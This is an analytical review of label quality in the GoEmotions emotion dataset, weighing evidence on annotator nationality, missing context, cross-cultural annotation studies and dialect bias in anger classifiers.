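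The most important omission is that no Indian group judged the same 1,000 labels, so Surge AI's 308 rejections don't show how much national background matters. If a new group of Indian readers had rejected 290 of the 1,000, national background would explain very little, and the cause would be carelessness, the instructions or the missing context. If they had rejected only 100, that would be strong evidence that American and Indian readers differ.

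Even people who accepted the figure disagreed about the cause. The Next Web's *Scathing study exposes Google’s harmful approach to AI development* (2022), an opinionated news article from the same week, defended the annotators by arguing that Google had given them an impossible task, because no single person could understand every comment without context. This goes too far, since annotators agreed well on gratitude and love, but it is a fair objection to blaming them for how they labelled a comment about traps.

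### Blind comparisons with GPT-4

*Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024) avoided some of the problems in Surge AI's test. The researchers had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, label 500 comments from GoEmotions and 500 texts from each of two other datasets. They then recruited 59 native speakers of American English living in the United States. These evaluators saw the human label and GPT-4's label side by side, in random order, without being told which was which. They rated each label's accuracy from 1 to 7 and chose the one they agreed with more.

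One of the other two datasets contains tweets from SemEval's 2018 competition, with 11 possible emotions. The other, ISEAR, contains people's descriptions of their own emotional experiences, with seven possible emotions. The researchers left out texts that GPT-4 refused to label and texts on which the two labels matched exactly.

| Dataset | Texts with differing labels | Human labels rated 1 to 3 | GPT-4 labels rated 1 to 3 | Votes for GPT-4 |
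|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 438 of 486 | 25.2% | 14.1% | 66.4% |
| SemEval 2018 | 438 of 488 | 25.0% | 15.8% | 58.2% |
| ISEAR | 124 of 483 | 23.8% | 19.2% | 60.7% |

A quarter of the ratings of GoEmotions labels fell on the inaccurate half of the scale, which makes it seem less likely that Surge AI exaggerated its 30% figure to sell its services. The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because Niu and colleagues oversampled rare emotions and calculated their percentages from individual ratings.

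But American evaluators were about as critical of the human labels on SemEval's tweets. If Indian annotators had made GoEmotions unusually inaccurate, its human labels should have scored much worse than those of the other datasets, but they scored only slightly worse. GPT-4 had a bigger lead on GoEmotions mostly because its own labels scored higher there. Evaluators rated 35% of them totally accurate, compared with 26% for the tweets. The researchers suggest that a long list of emotions tires people more than it does GPT-4. The Indian annotators' unfamiliarity with American culture could still have caused errors, because Niu and colleagues don't report who labelled the tweets, and those annotators may have been unfamiliar with it too. The comparison does suggest that a high rate of disputed labels is normal for emotion datasets.

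The American evaluators also disagreed with one another. When all three said they could confidently describe a comment's emotion, they all preferred the same label only 40.5% of the time. If each had independently picked GPT-4's label at random 62% of the time, matching its overall share, all three would have agreed on about 29% of comments. A panel of three Americans is therefore an unreliable standard for deciding which Indian labels are wrong.

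### American annotators start from scratch

In a second experiment, Niu and colleagues had Americans label GoEmotions comments without seeing any earlier labels. One group of 29 annotators chose from 30 emotions, and another group of 29 chose from 11. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of emotions two people both chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If one person picks joy and approval and another picks only joy, the index is 1/2.

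The average was only 0.20 with 30 emotions and 0.29 with 11. A higher figure is expected with fewer options, so this doesn't show that the short list gave better labels. Annotators using the long list found it more mentally demanding and took 25 seconds per comment, against 18 with the short one. But annotators using the short list felt restricted by it on 33.5% of comments, compared with 11.6% with the long list. A long list probably causes some errors through fatigue, while a short one forces people to choose emotions that don't quite fit.

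Low agreement isn't limited to Indian annotators. The paper doesn't give the same index for the original Indian pool, so we can't tell which group agreed more. It also doesn't report how often the new American labels matched the old Indian ones. That comparison would have been close to the control that Surge AI's test lacked, though the groups also differed in label lists, recruitment and pay.

### Language models as auditors

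An automatic audit can cover the whole dataset, but the result depends on what counts as an error. Niu and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the human ones on 42,287 GoEmotions training comments and found no shared emotion on about 61% of them. That figure can't be the error rate of the human labels, because American evaluators who compared conflicting labels preferred the human one a third of the time.

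The researchers then trained a classifier only on the comments where GPT-4's labels overlapped with the annotators'. On similarly filtered test comments, its F1 rose from 0.578 to 0.620. On the full set of human-labelled test comments, F1 fell from 0.472 to 0.442, although average recall improved. Discarding disputed comments probably removes some errors, but it also removes hard comments. If sarcastic comments are missing from both training and testing, the score will overstate how well the classifier works.

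Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, use a more forgiving standard, calling a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept the reasoning behind it. To find unreasonable labels, they put a comment and its label among the examples in a language model's prompt, then asked the model to label that same comment. The model could copy the label it was given, so if it gives a different one, the existing label probably conflicts strongly with what the model learned in training.

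The researchers tried this on GoEmotions after merging its 27 emotions into seven groups. The models rejected aggregated labels more often than individual annotators' labels. Combining votes can therefore produce a label that is less sensible than the individual readings behind it. However, the method can't settle disagreements that stem from nationality, because a model trained on far more American than Indian English could reject an Indian annotator's label for the same reason an American would.

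*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread of the annotators' choices with the spread of repeated answers from four language models. All the annotators chose the same emotion on only 13.6% of GoEmotions comments. The models matched the annotators best on gratitude and love, where the words usually make the emotion clear, and worst on approval and realization, where a reader has to infer more.

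Three of the four models chose annoyance about 10 percentage points more often than the annotators did. This is a little surprising if the annotators' main fault was seeing negative emotions everywhere, although they could have overused annoyance for swearing and underused it for everything else. A smaller model trained on GoEmotions came much closer to the annotators' distribution of labels than the four models that weren't. The annotators must therefore have been somewhat consistent, since a model can't learn to predict random errors. But that consistency could come from a shared misunderstanding of slang, a habit of choosing neutral when unsure, or a good interpretation that the other models lacked.

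A label can also be missing because annotators applied a stricter standard for it. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one model to predict labels in the style of several datasets. On the same 2,765 texts, the model predicted fear for 7.6% in the style of GoEmotions and 70.8% in the style of BRIGHTER, another emotion dataset. Yet both sets of predictions ranked the texts in nearly the same order from least to most fearful (rank correlation 0.897). Much of the gap came from how common the fear label was in each dataset. GoEmotions also lets annotators choose nervousness, but counting nervousness as fear hardly reduced the difference. An auditor who applied BRIGHTER's standard to GoEmotions would therefore find thousands of missing fear labels.

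### How much one national pool varies

Some of the disagreement in GoEmotions comes from differences between individual annotators. Öhman and colleagues used all 211,225 rows of annotator-level labels to compare the number of emotions each annotator chose with the average among others who labelled the same comment. If someone picks two emotions where everyone else picks one, the difference is +1. Averaging these differences over all the comments a person labelled shows whether they tend to choose more emotions than other annotators or received more emotional comments.

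For the 76 annotators with at least 100 such comparisons, the averages ranged from about −0.24 to +1.94, and the second highest was +0.71. Half were between −0.12 and +0.10. The few who chose many emotions had extra influence on the aggregated labels, because each additional choice could supply the second vote an emotion needs.

Annotators also drew the boundaries between similar emotions in different places. The researchers looked at six pairs, including anger and annoyance, joy and excitement, and sadness and grief. Even after adjusting for people who choose many emotions in general, some annotators often used both labels in a pair while others kept them apart. The same person could combine one pair and separate another. If one annotator marks a complaint as anger and another marks it as both anger and annoyance, neither has necessarily misunderstood it.

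Annotators also differed in how often they marked comments as very unclear, from 0 to about 12.6% of the time among those with at least 100 annotations. Some of this variation may reflect which comments they received, since the researchers didn't adjust for difficulty. Still, it suggests that some annotators marked confusing comments as unclear while others chose neutral or guessed. An auditor who sees only the final label can't tell these responses apart.

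All of these annotators were from India, so nationality can't explain this variation, though region, age or experience might. Öhman and colleagues make no claim about culture, but their results make it risky to compare a handful of Indians with a handful of Americans. If one of the Americans habitually chose two extra emotions per comment, that person's habit could look like a national difference.

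### What hiding the context does

Surge AI's best evidence that context matters is a comment that calls for jail time based on a person's race. The comment is alarming in a forum about law, but in a forum about inventing fantasy worlds it is about elves. Annotators could not work out which forum it came from using cultural knowledge, however much they had.

Yang, Kommineni and colleagues (2023), in *Context Unlocks Emotions*, looked for comments in GoEmotions that can be read in more than one way. "Noooo not the booze" is labelled neutral. The writer might be refusing a drink, in which case neutral is plausible, or might have just watched someone spill one. "Wow!!!" is labelled excitement and surprise, but the researchers list nine other emotions that would also fit, from admiration to anger.

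Researchers asked GPT-4 which comments failed to convey their labelled emotion, then had it add a sentence or two to those comments to express it. People proficient in English rated how well each label fitted on a scale from 1 to 5. With the additions, the average rating rose from 2.74 to 3.64 for approval and from 3.01 to 3.67 for anger. It rose for all nine labels tested, although the increases for amusement and disapproval weren't statistically significant.

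This shows that a little context can change how people judge a label, but it doesn't show that the original labels were right. GPT-4 knew the label and wrote the context to suit it, and a good writer with enough freedom to invent context could make almost any label in the dataset seem right. For example, one comment labelled admiration calls a woman crazy and "the straightjacket type". GPT-4 added two sentences about respecting her dedication and passion, but the real thread may have contained nothing like them.

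*MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) found that the amount of context annotators see changes the labels they give and the performance of classifiers trained on those labels. In their review of earlier work, Niu and colleagues write that context generally brings labels closer to the emotions speakers report, but can also make labels less consistent because the order in which people see the texts affects their judgments.

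Context doesn't remove disagreement, even among similar people. In Öhman and Koufakou's *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), three research assistants read the whole of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* before labelling it sentence by sentence. All were women in their mid-twenties and native speakers of English. The two who labelled most of the book chose the same main emotion on only 42% of items, and shared at least one emotion on 62%. It would be hard to call either of two annotators mistaken about the passage where the old fisherman tells himself to chew his raw fish well. One chose disgust, anger and anticipation, while the other chose anger and anticipation and added determination, which wasn't on the list.

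A novel is subtler than most Reddit comments, so these figures may overstate the disagreement that would remain on Reddit. Understanding the context can also require background knowledge. Almost anyone who sees the name of a bodybuilding forum will understand "traps", but a thread full of jokes about US senators may only confuse a reader who doesn't follow American politics. Researchers would have to test whether context helps Indian annotators more or less than American ones.

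### A test that would separate the causes

The test needs annotators from India and the United States. Within each country, researchers would randomly assign half the annotators to see only the comment and half to also see the subreddit and the conversation above it. All four groups would label the same comments with the same instructions, list of emotions and pay, and nobody would see existing labels.

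Suppose the researchers measure how often annotators read friendly swearing as anger or annoyance. These invented results show how the design would distinguish between the main explanations:

| If the main cause is | India, comment only | India, with context | US, comment only | US, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 50% | 15% | 45% | 12% |
| National background | 50% | 45% | 20% | 16% |
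| Lack of knowledge that context can supply | 50% | 20% | 20% | 15% |

The last two rows look identical if everyone sees only the comment, which is why comparing countries without varying the context isn't enough. The figure that separates them is the change in the gap between countries:

(India − US, comment only) − (India − US, with context)

The difference is 1 percentage point in the second row (30 − 29) and 25 points in the third (30 − 5). If all four groups misread the swearing equally often, the cause would more likely be the label list, the instructions or careless work.

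Each group would need to be fairly large because individuals vary so much. Suppose the measured rates within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With five people per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 25 points, enough to hide most of the effects in the table. With 50 people per group, it is about 8 points, and the margin for the change in the gap would be about 11 points because that calculation compares all four groups.

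This study wouldn't be expensive. If 50 people in each group labelled 50 comments each, they could give 500 comments five sets of labels in every condition, or 10,000 sets in all. Paying the annotators would cost about $800 at the 25 seconds per comment and $11.60 an hour in Niu and colleagues' experiments. Reading the conversations would take longer, but even three times that sum is small for a dataset so widely used.

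The researchers should also ask annotators about their Reddit use, their knowledge of American politics and the varieties of English they read. Otherwise, a difference between countries could arise just because more of the Americans used Reddit. Some comments should be unambiguous, such as the remark about repulsive children, to measure carelessness in each group. Others should come from Indian subreddits. If unfamiliarity causes the errors, the Americans should make more of them there.

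Finally, the researchers could return to the annotators a few weeks later, much as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did with their sentence pairs. They would explain the slang, show everyone the full conversation and ask whether each label should stand. An annotator who withdraws the "anger" label after learning what "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" means had made a mistake. If someone understands the joke about dying and still chooses "neutral", they read it differently.

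## Annotators from different countries reading the same English

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how people from different countries label the emotions in the same Reddit comments. Niu and colleagues came close when they had Americans relabel GoEmotions comments, but they didn't report a comparison with the Indian annotators' labels. The evidence on nationality comes from related judgments, mainly about whether a text is sarcastic, ironic, unsafe or hateful.

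The claim at issue is that people from two countries who read the same English text and answer the same question will choose different labels because of where they come from. It isn't enough to show that an Indian and an American disagree, since two Indians often disagree too. The relevant figure is the extra disagreement:

extra disagreement = disagreement between countries − average disagreement within them

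Suppose two Indian annotators choose different labels for 40% of comments, two American annotators for 36%, and an Indian and an American for 43%. The average within countries is 38%, so the difference in nationality adds 5 points. Those 5 points may come from something correlated with nationality, such as the variety of English a person grew up with or the time they spend on Reddit.

### Two Indian linguists and American sarcasm

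The closest parallel to the complaint about GoEmotions is a study of sarcasm. In *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016) had two Indian linguists judge whether American tweets and forum posts were sarcastic. The texts came from two datasets that American annotators had already labelled, one of 2,278 tweets and one of 5,854 posts.

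| Who is compared | Tweets: agreement | Tweets: kappa | Posts: agreement | Posts: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two linguists | 86% | 0.69 | 93% | 0.70 |
| Linguist 1 and the Americans | 80% | 0.52 | 90% | 0.57 |
| Linguist 2 and the Americans | 80% | 0.51 | 83% | 0.29 |

On tweets, each linguist disagreed with the Americans about 6 points more often than with her colleague. On forum posts, the difference was 3 points for one linguist and 9 for the other. The Americans who labelled the tweets agreed with one another (kappa 0.81) more than the linguists did, so the extra disagreement on tweets is probably somewhat more than 6 points.

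The linguists often missed sarcasm in forum posts, as Surge AI's examples might suggest. Linguist 1 missed 33% of the posts that Americans had called sarcastic, and linguist 2 missed 59%. On tweets, linguist 1 missed only 15% of the sarcastic ones but saw sarcasm in 22% of those the Americans considered sincere. Most of the tweets were sincere, so that comes to roughly 80 missed and 400 wrongly suspected, if the Americans were right. The linguists had grown suspicious of every sentence because their task was to look for sarcasm. The GoEmotions annotators had to say which emotions a comment expressed, and people who aren't looking for sarcasm will probably miss more of it.

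Many of the linguists' difficulties came from not knowing particular facts. They had to look up Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support became the subject of a political dispute. They labelled "Suns out and I'm working,#yay" as sincere, partly because they weren't sure that a sunny day is pleasant, given the heat in India. But they were also puzzled by a tweet about West Ham, a London football club whose players many Americans wouldn't have recognised either.

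The study doesn't isolate the effect of nationality. Both linguists were over 50 and followed only international news, and no American linguists of a similar age relabelled the texts. Their age, their variety of English or a lack of experience with Twitter could each explain part of the gap. The two linguists also differed from each other, with one missing 33% of the sarcastic posts and the other 59%, even though they shared a nationality, sex and profession.

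Joshi and colleagues then trained classifiers on the American and the Indian labels and tested both against the American ones. With Indian training labels, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 74.1% on tweets and from 83.9% to 79.4% on forum posts. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the linguists' difficulties did little harm to the classifiers. This conclusion seems too optimistic, because a six-point drop would matter to most developers, and a non-significant result doesn't show that the true drop is zero.

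The researchers also tried to predict from a text's wording whether the Indian and American annotators would label it differently. Their predictions scored 0.56 for tweets and 0.59 for posts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With these methods, at least, a developer couldn't have picked out in advance the texts that needed an American reader.

### How much disagreement nationality adds

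With only two linguists, it is hard to tell national differences from personal ones. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,061 people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to judge whether 1,580 online posts were hate speech. More than half the posts came from Reddit. Five people from each country judged each post, and their majority vote became that country's label.

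All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 judgments on each post, ignoring nationality. The majority votes of these groups matched on about 81% of posts, so most of the disagreement between countries also appears between random groups. Nationality adds about 2 percentage points of disagreement on average, and about 7 for Singapore and South Africa.

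The 2 points may be an underestimate because the random groups mixed all five nationalities, so some of their disagreement was also due to nationality. Two groups of five from the same country would be a better baseline, but that would require ten annotators per country for every post. Lee and colleagues also found that annotators from countries with more different cultural norms tended to agree less, with a correlation of −0.66 across the ten country pairs, which would be surprising if the differences were just noise.

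None of these annotators was Indian, but Google has compared Indian and American annotators on another task. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had people judge 990 conversations between a person and a chatbot. Each annotator answered 24 questions about whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe in some way, and 40 annotators judged each conversation. The main results come from 52 Indians and 44 Americans.

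The paper measures disagreement as a distance between two people's sets of answers. Converted into numbers of questions, the results are:

| Who is compared | Questions answered differently, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Two Americans | 1.1 |
| Two Indians | 2.3 |
| Any two annotators | 1.7 |

The last figure, the overall average, includes pairs of one Indian and one American, which should make up about half of all pairs. It is almost exactly midway between 1.1 and 2.3. If the two countries had leaned towards different answers, these mixed pairs would have pulled it well above that midpoint. The calculation is rough, because the paper doesn't say how many people of each nationality judged each conversation. But it suggests that the main difference was that Indians disagreed more with one another, and there is little sign of a shared Indian view that Americans rejected.

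### Irony on Reddit and Twitter

*EPIC* (Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023), an irony dataset, is the closest published data to GoEmotions in both its texts and its annotators. It contains 3,000 posts, each with a reply, half from Reddit and half from Twitter, with 600 from each of Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States. Seventy-four native English speakers, about 15 from each country, read posts with their replies and judged whether each reply was ironic. Everyone read texts from all five countries, so the writer's nationality and the reader's varied separately.

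The paper doesn't report how often annotators agreed within and between nationalities. It compares each annotator with the majority vote on the texts they judged. The average kappa was 0.413 for Indian annotators and 0.500 for Irish annotators, so the Indian annotators were further from the majority, which consisted mostly of people from other countries. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). Because the paper singles out this pair from ten possible ones, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Less careful work by a few of the 15 Indian annotators could also have lowered their average.

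Indian annotators weren't unusually bad at noticing irony, or unusually quick to see it. A follow-up by Frenda, Lo and colleagues, *Does Anyone see the Irony here?*, gives the number of texts that each nationality's majority labelled as ironic or not, leaving out a test set. From those counts, the share labelled ironic was:

| Nationality | Labelled ironic |
|---|---|
| Australian | 33% |
| British | 30% |
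| Indian | 29% |
| Irish | 26% |
| American | 26% |

These figures can't show whether annotators from different countries found the same texts ironic. Each text had fewer than five annotators on average, so many had none from a given country. Indian annotators produced a clear label for only 1,175 of the roughly 2,450 texts outside the test set.

Casola, Frenda and colleagues (2024), in *MultiPICo*, extended the project to nine languages. The English part has the same number of annotators as the original and almost exactly the same number of judgments, so it is evidently the same data with a new analysis. The analysis uses a polarization index, which is high when each group agrees internally but the groups disagree with one another. For k groups it is

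P = (1/k) × Σ a(group) × (1 − a(everyone))

where a is agreement, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. If two women call a reply sincere and two men call it ironic, each group has an agreement of 1 and everyone together has 0, so P is 1. The researchers compared the real index with what they got after dividing the same annotators into groups at random.

For English, dividing annotators by nationality gave an index only 4.1% higher than dividing them at random. Dividing them by age, gender, ethnicity, student status or employment raised it by 11.6% to 21.5%. At first glance, nationality matters least of the traits the study recorded.

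A cautious reader might not put much weight on that ranking, because the index barely reflects nationality in this dataset.

If a text has one reader from each of five countries, no national group can disagree internally, and rearranging the nationalities can't change the result. With fewer than five readers per text, many national groups had only one reader. The other languages fit this explanation. French and Portuguese, with two nationalities each and so more readers per nationality, showed increases of 19.5% and 13.9%. German, with three nationalities, and Spanish, with five, showed increases of about 4%, like English.

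### Nationality or recruitment?

None of these studies fully separates the effect of nationality from the effect of how the researchers recruited annotators. Lee and colleagues used the crowdwork site Prolific in Australia, Britain and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, and Tictag in Singapore. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others, and some of that difference may come from who works on Tictag.

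Frenda and colleagues recruited all their annotators through Prolific, but found nobody there who lived in India. Their 15 Indian annotators were Indian nationals living elsewhere, who had probably come across more British or American slang than someone who has always lived in India. The study may therefore understate how differently people in India would read the same replies.

The chatbot study used two pools of workers, and the pool seems to have mattered about as much as the country. On average, two Indians from the first pool disagreed on 1.6 of the 24 questions, the same as two Americans from the second. Two Indians from the second pool disagreed on 2.9, and two Americans from the first on only 0.7. A few careless people could produce gaps like these. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, describe what appears to be the public release of the same ratings, from which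 they removed 13 of 173 annotators for poor work. The earlier paper doesn't mention removing anyone.

Language variety is just as hard to separate from nationality. Casola and colleagues assumed that native speakers from a country speak that country's variety, which is reasonable on average but makes it impossible to compare, say, two Indians who grew up with different kinds of English. The comparisons also don't distinguish Reddit users from non-users.

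Recruiting enough people for a better test is feasible. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensive language, had 4,309 participants from 21 countries, including 554 from the Indian cultural sphere and 551 from North America. With groups of that size, researchers could compare Indians with Americans separately among Reddit users and among people who had never visited the site.

### Feelings about the same situation

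*CULEMO* covers emotions directly, but it is less relevant to GoEmotions than the studies of sarcasm and irony. It uses 400 questions, such as how you would feel if you did not tip the waiter at a restaurant. At least five people in each of six countries answered each question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. Agreement between two countries' majority answers ranged from the 29% already mentioned, for Germany and India, to 55% for the United Arab Emirates paired with either Ethiopia or Germany.

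These questions measure what respondents feel themselves, while GoEmotions annotators label what the writer is expressing. A German might feel nothing about leaving no tip and an American might feel guilty, but both could still label "forgot to tip her, I feel awful" as remorse.

The Americans read the questions in English, the Germans in German and the Indians in Hindi, so the study can't separate the effect of nationality from that of language. Some of the differences may come from translation or from what the emotion words mean in each language. Germans and Emiratis both chose the neutral option often, which raises their agreement even if they have little else in common. Familiarity with Reddit isn't a factor, because the questions aren't Reddit comments.

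The researchers also looked for situations that would bring out cultural differences, so the 29% figure is weak evidence about everyday text. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) went further by using language models to predict the emotion that each of about 42,000 scenarios would arouse in speakers of seven languages, and discarding those with the same prediction for every language. About 7,000 remained after this and other filters. Such a dataset is useful for testing whether software can recognise cultural differences, but it can't show how common they are. Studies of offensive language can have the same limitation. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), for example, prioritised comments that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

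### The in-group advantage

Psychologists have studied a similar question with faces and voices for decades. In *On the Universality and Cultural Specificity of Emotion Recognition* (2002), Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined many experiments in which people judged emotional expressions from their own and other cultures. People recognised emotions from other cultures better than chance, but they also showed the in-group advantage already described for voices. This advantage appeared between national, ethnic and regional groups, and was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other.

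David Matsumoto, another psychologist, objected that many of the experiments couldn't establish such an advantage. If Americans and Japanese people both judge only American faces, and the Americans do better, they may just be better at the task. In a fair test, both groups would judge equally clear expressions from both groups. The same objection applies to the sarcasm study, in which Indians read American texts but nobody read Indian ones.

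The later paper *Toward a Dialect Theory* (Elfenbein et al., 2007) suggests that the advantage comes from local differences in how people express emotion. People from Quebec and Gabon posed facial expressions, and the two groups used somewhat different muscles for some of the same emotions. Judges from both places did better with photographs of their own group, but this advantage disappeared for standardised expressions without the local differences.

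This is only an analogy, but if text works in a similar way, readers should have an advantage with their own country's idioms and little or none with plain statements. Contact with the other culture should also matter, and an Indian who spends hours a day on American forums has had a lot of it.

### Which texts divide countries

The hate speech study gives this idea some support. Two countries' labels matched on 80.5% of the posts from an older, mainly North American dataset, but on only 76.2% of those that Lee and colleagues had collected from the four countries outside North America. One of the Australian posts contains a slur for Aboriginal people. Most Australian, British and South African annotators called the post hateful, while most American and Singaporean annotators did not, perhaps because they didn't know the word.

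Two of the researchers also assigned a likely reason to each of 400 posts whose labels differed between countries. The most common reason was sarcasm, followed by personal bias on divisive topics and then swearing. These reasons are guesses about what the annotators were thinking, and the two researchers at first agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56). Still, sarcasm and swearing are also prominent in Surge AI's list of doubtful labels.

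Nationality may not affect how annotators label most comments. In the sarcasm and hate speech studies, it added between about 2 and 9 points of disagreement, which is small beside the 30% of GoEmotions labels that Surge AI's workers rejected. If nationality has a similar effect on emotion labels, most of those rejections had some other cause. However, the annotators in those studies chose between two answers, while GoEmotions offers 28, which leaves more room for national habits to affect the choice. An average can also hide a large effect on a minority of comments, such as those with American slang.

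### Indian annotators and Indian English

Replacing Indian annotators with Americans would create the opposite problem for Indian texts. In the invented comment "the film was good timepass", the Indian English word "timepass" means something mildly entertaining that fills the time. An American who doesn't know the word might read the comment as a complaint about wasted time and label it as annoyance.

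Casola and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in the irony data. For each nationality, they took the texts that most of its annotators had called ironic and measured how divided those annotators were from everyone else. When Indian annotators saw irony in Indian texts, the polarization index was 0.50, the highest of the 25 combinations of reader and text. When they saw it in American texts, the index was 0.35, the lowest of the five values for Indian annotators. Indians apparently noticed irony in Indian replies that other people missed or didn't accept, while their readings of American replies were less unusual. These figures are uncertain because each text had few readers, and Australians showed no such pattern for Australian texts.

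Some researchers now choose annotators who speak the same variety of English as the writers. For *BESSTIE*, a sentiment and sarcasm dataset by Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, native speakers of Australian, Indian and British English labelled reviews and Reddit comments in their own varieties. GoEmotions instead used one pool of Indian annotators for comments from all 482 subreddits, whichever country the writers came from.

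## Dialect, profanity and false anger in trained models

An emotion classifier learns which words tend to go with which labels, then applies those associations to people whose writing the annotators never saw. Demszky and colleagues list "fuck", "hate", "fucking", "angry" and "dare" as the five words most strongly associated with anger in GoEmotions. "Fucking" and "shit" are also in the top five for annoyance. No swearword is in the top five for joy, excitement or any other positive emotion, with the possible exception of "lmao".

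Modern classifiers process whole sentences, so they can learn that "fucking brilliant" is praise, but only if the training data contain such phrases with positive labels. If annotators label friendly swearing as anger, as Surge AI's examples suggest they sometimes did, those comments strengthen the classifier's association between swearing and anger.

The rule isn't baseless, though. On Vent, an app where people choose an emotion for their own posts, 32% of posts in the Anger category contain obscene words, compared with 10% of those in the Positive category, as *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reports. If the two categories were equally common, the share of posts with obscene words that were angry would be

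0.32 / (0.32 + 0.10) ≈ 0.76

Guessing anger whenever a swearword appears would be correct about three-quarters of the time, so a classifier would learn to treat swearing as a sign of anger even if its training labels were accurate.

A classifier that treats swearing as a sign of anger can harm one group more than another, even if every training label is correct. Suppose it labels every post with a swearword as angry. If one group swears in 10% of its friendly posts and another in 30%, the classifier will mislabel those shares of each group's friendly posts. If the second group wrote few of the training texts, training will do little to correct these errors. A high rate of false anger for one group could therefore come from biased labels or from accurate labels on too few of that group's texts.

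### Earlier findings on offensive language

Software that detects offensive language has a similar problem. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American Vernacular English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts their further finding that annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. That experiment is good evidence that some of the bias comes from annotators, because the tweets stayed the same and only the annotators' knowledge changed.

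Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers tended to label tweets in African American Vernacular English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared the scores of Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, with the ratings of different annotators. For anti-Black language, the API's scores were closer to the ratings of annotators who ranked high on a scale of racist beliefs.

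Developers can reduce the problem without new labels. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, in which a classifier learns both to do its task and to ignore signs of dialect. Their classifier wrongly flagged AAVE substantially less often and detected hate speech about as well as before.

Emotion classifiers need a separate test, however, because offensiveness isn't an emotion. A cheerful joke can offend people, for example, and a furious complaint can be polite.

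### The Los Angeles tweets

The main test so far is *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. They removed very short tweets and those with links, then scored the remaining 2.7 million for features of AAVE, such as "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday"), a missing "is" or "are" ("She a nurse") and "done" for completed actions ("she done left already"). Software gave each feature a score from 0 to 1, and the average was the tweet's dialect density. Tweets with a density of at least 0.07 counted as dialect-heavy.

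Dialect density is only a rough guide to whether a tweet's author is African American, because not all African Americans use AAVE and other people have adopted parts of it. But dialect density correlated at 0.68 with the share of African American residents in the neighbourhood a tweet came from.

The researchers then chose 875 tweets, about half of them dialect-heavy, for people to label. The paper mostly gives the number of annotators as 12, but once as 11, and four of them co-wrote it. Three annotators, the in-group, were African American speakers of AAVE, and the other nine did not speak it. The annotators rated seven emotions in each tweet as absent, slight or strong.

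The researchers tested the classifiers against reference labels drawn from the annotators' ratings. For the 406 dialect-heavy tweets they used only the in-group annotators' ratings, and for the rest they used everyone's. They call these labels "silver" rather than "gold" because three people can't represent a whole community. Of the dialect-heavy tweets, 76% had ratings from two in-group annotators and 24% from only one. The other tweets had 3.4 annotators on average.

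### How the annotators differed

In-group annotators marked anger in AAVE tweets more often than outsiders did. They also marked every other emotion more often, except that outsiders marked more disgust in dialect-heavy tweets. The differences were statistically significant for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Among tweets with profanity, the groups differed significantly on sadness, disgust and love, but not on anger.

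The outsiders' labels did follow profanity more closely than the in-group annotators' labels did. Two of the AAVE features involve profanity: the n-word, and compounds such as "some random-ass bar". The researchers used linear regression to estimate how much each feature shifted each person's ratings. The n-word had an average effect of 0.29 on outsiders' ratings and 0.17 on in-group annotators' ratings, and the compounds had effects of 0.21 and 0.17. For in-group annotators, the most influential feature was "done" for completed actions. These averages are rough because they combine all the emotions and leave out effects that weren't statistically significant.

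The results suggest that outsiders relied more on swearwords to identify emotion, not that they saw too much anger overall. An outsider can mark anger less often than an in-group annotator and still mark it on the wrong tweets.

In-group annotators also agreed more about anger: their average pairwise kappa was 0.71, compared with 0.50 among outsiders. This agreement makes the reference labels for anger more credible than one might expect of labels from one or two people per tweet.

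### False anger in four models

Dorn and colleagues tested seven models, of which three performed poorly on every emotion. The four better ones were:

- SpanEmo, a classifier trained on tweets
- a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa and trained on GoEmotions
- GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI
- Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on material such as oral histories and community publications

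Of the tweets that the reference labels mark as not angry, the table gives the percentage that each model labelled as angry. The paper reports both percentages only for SpanEmo. The approximate figures are calculated from each model's ratio and overall false anger rate.

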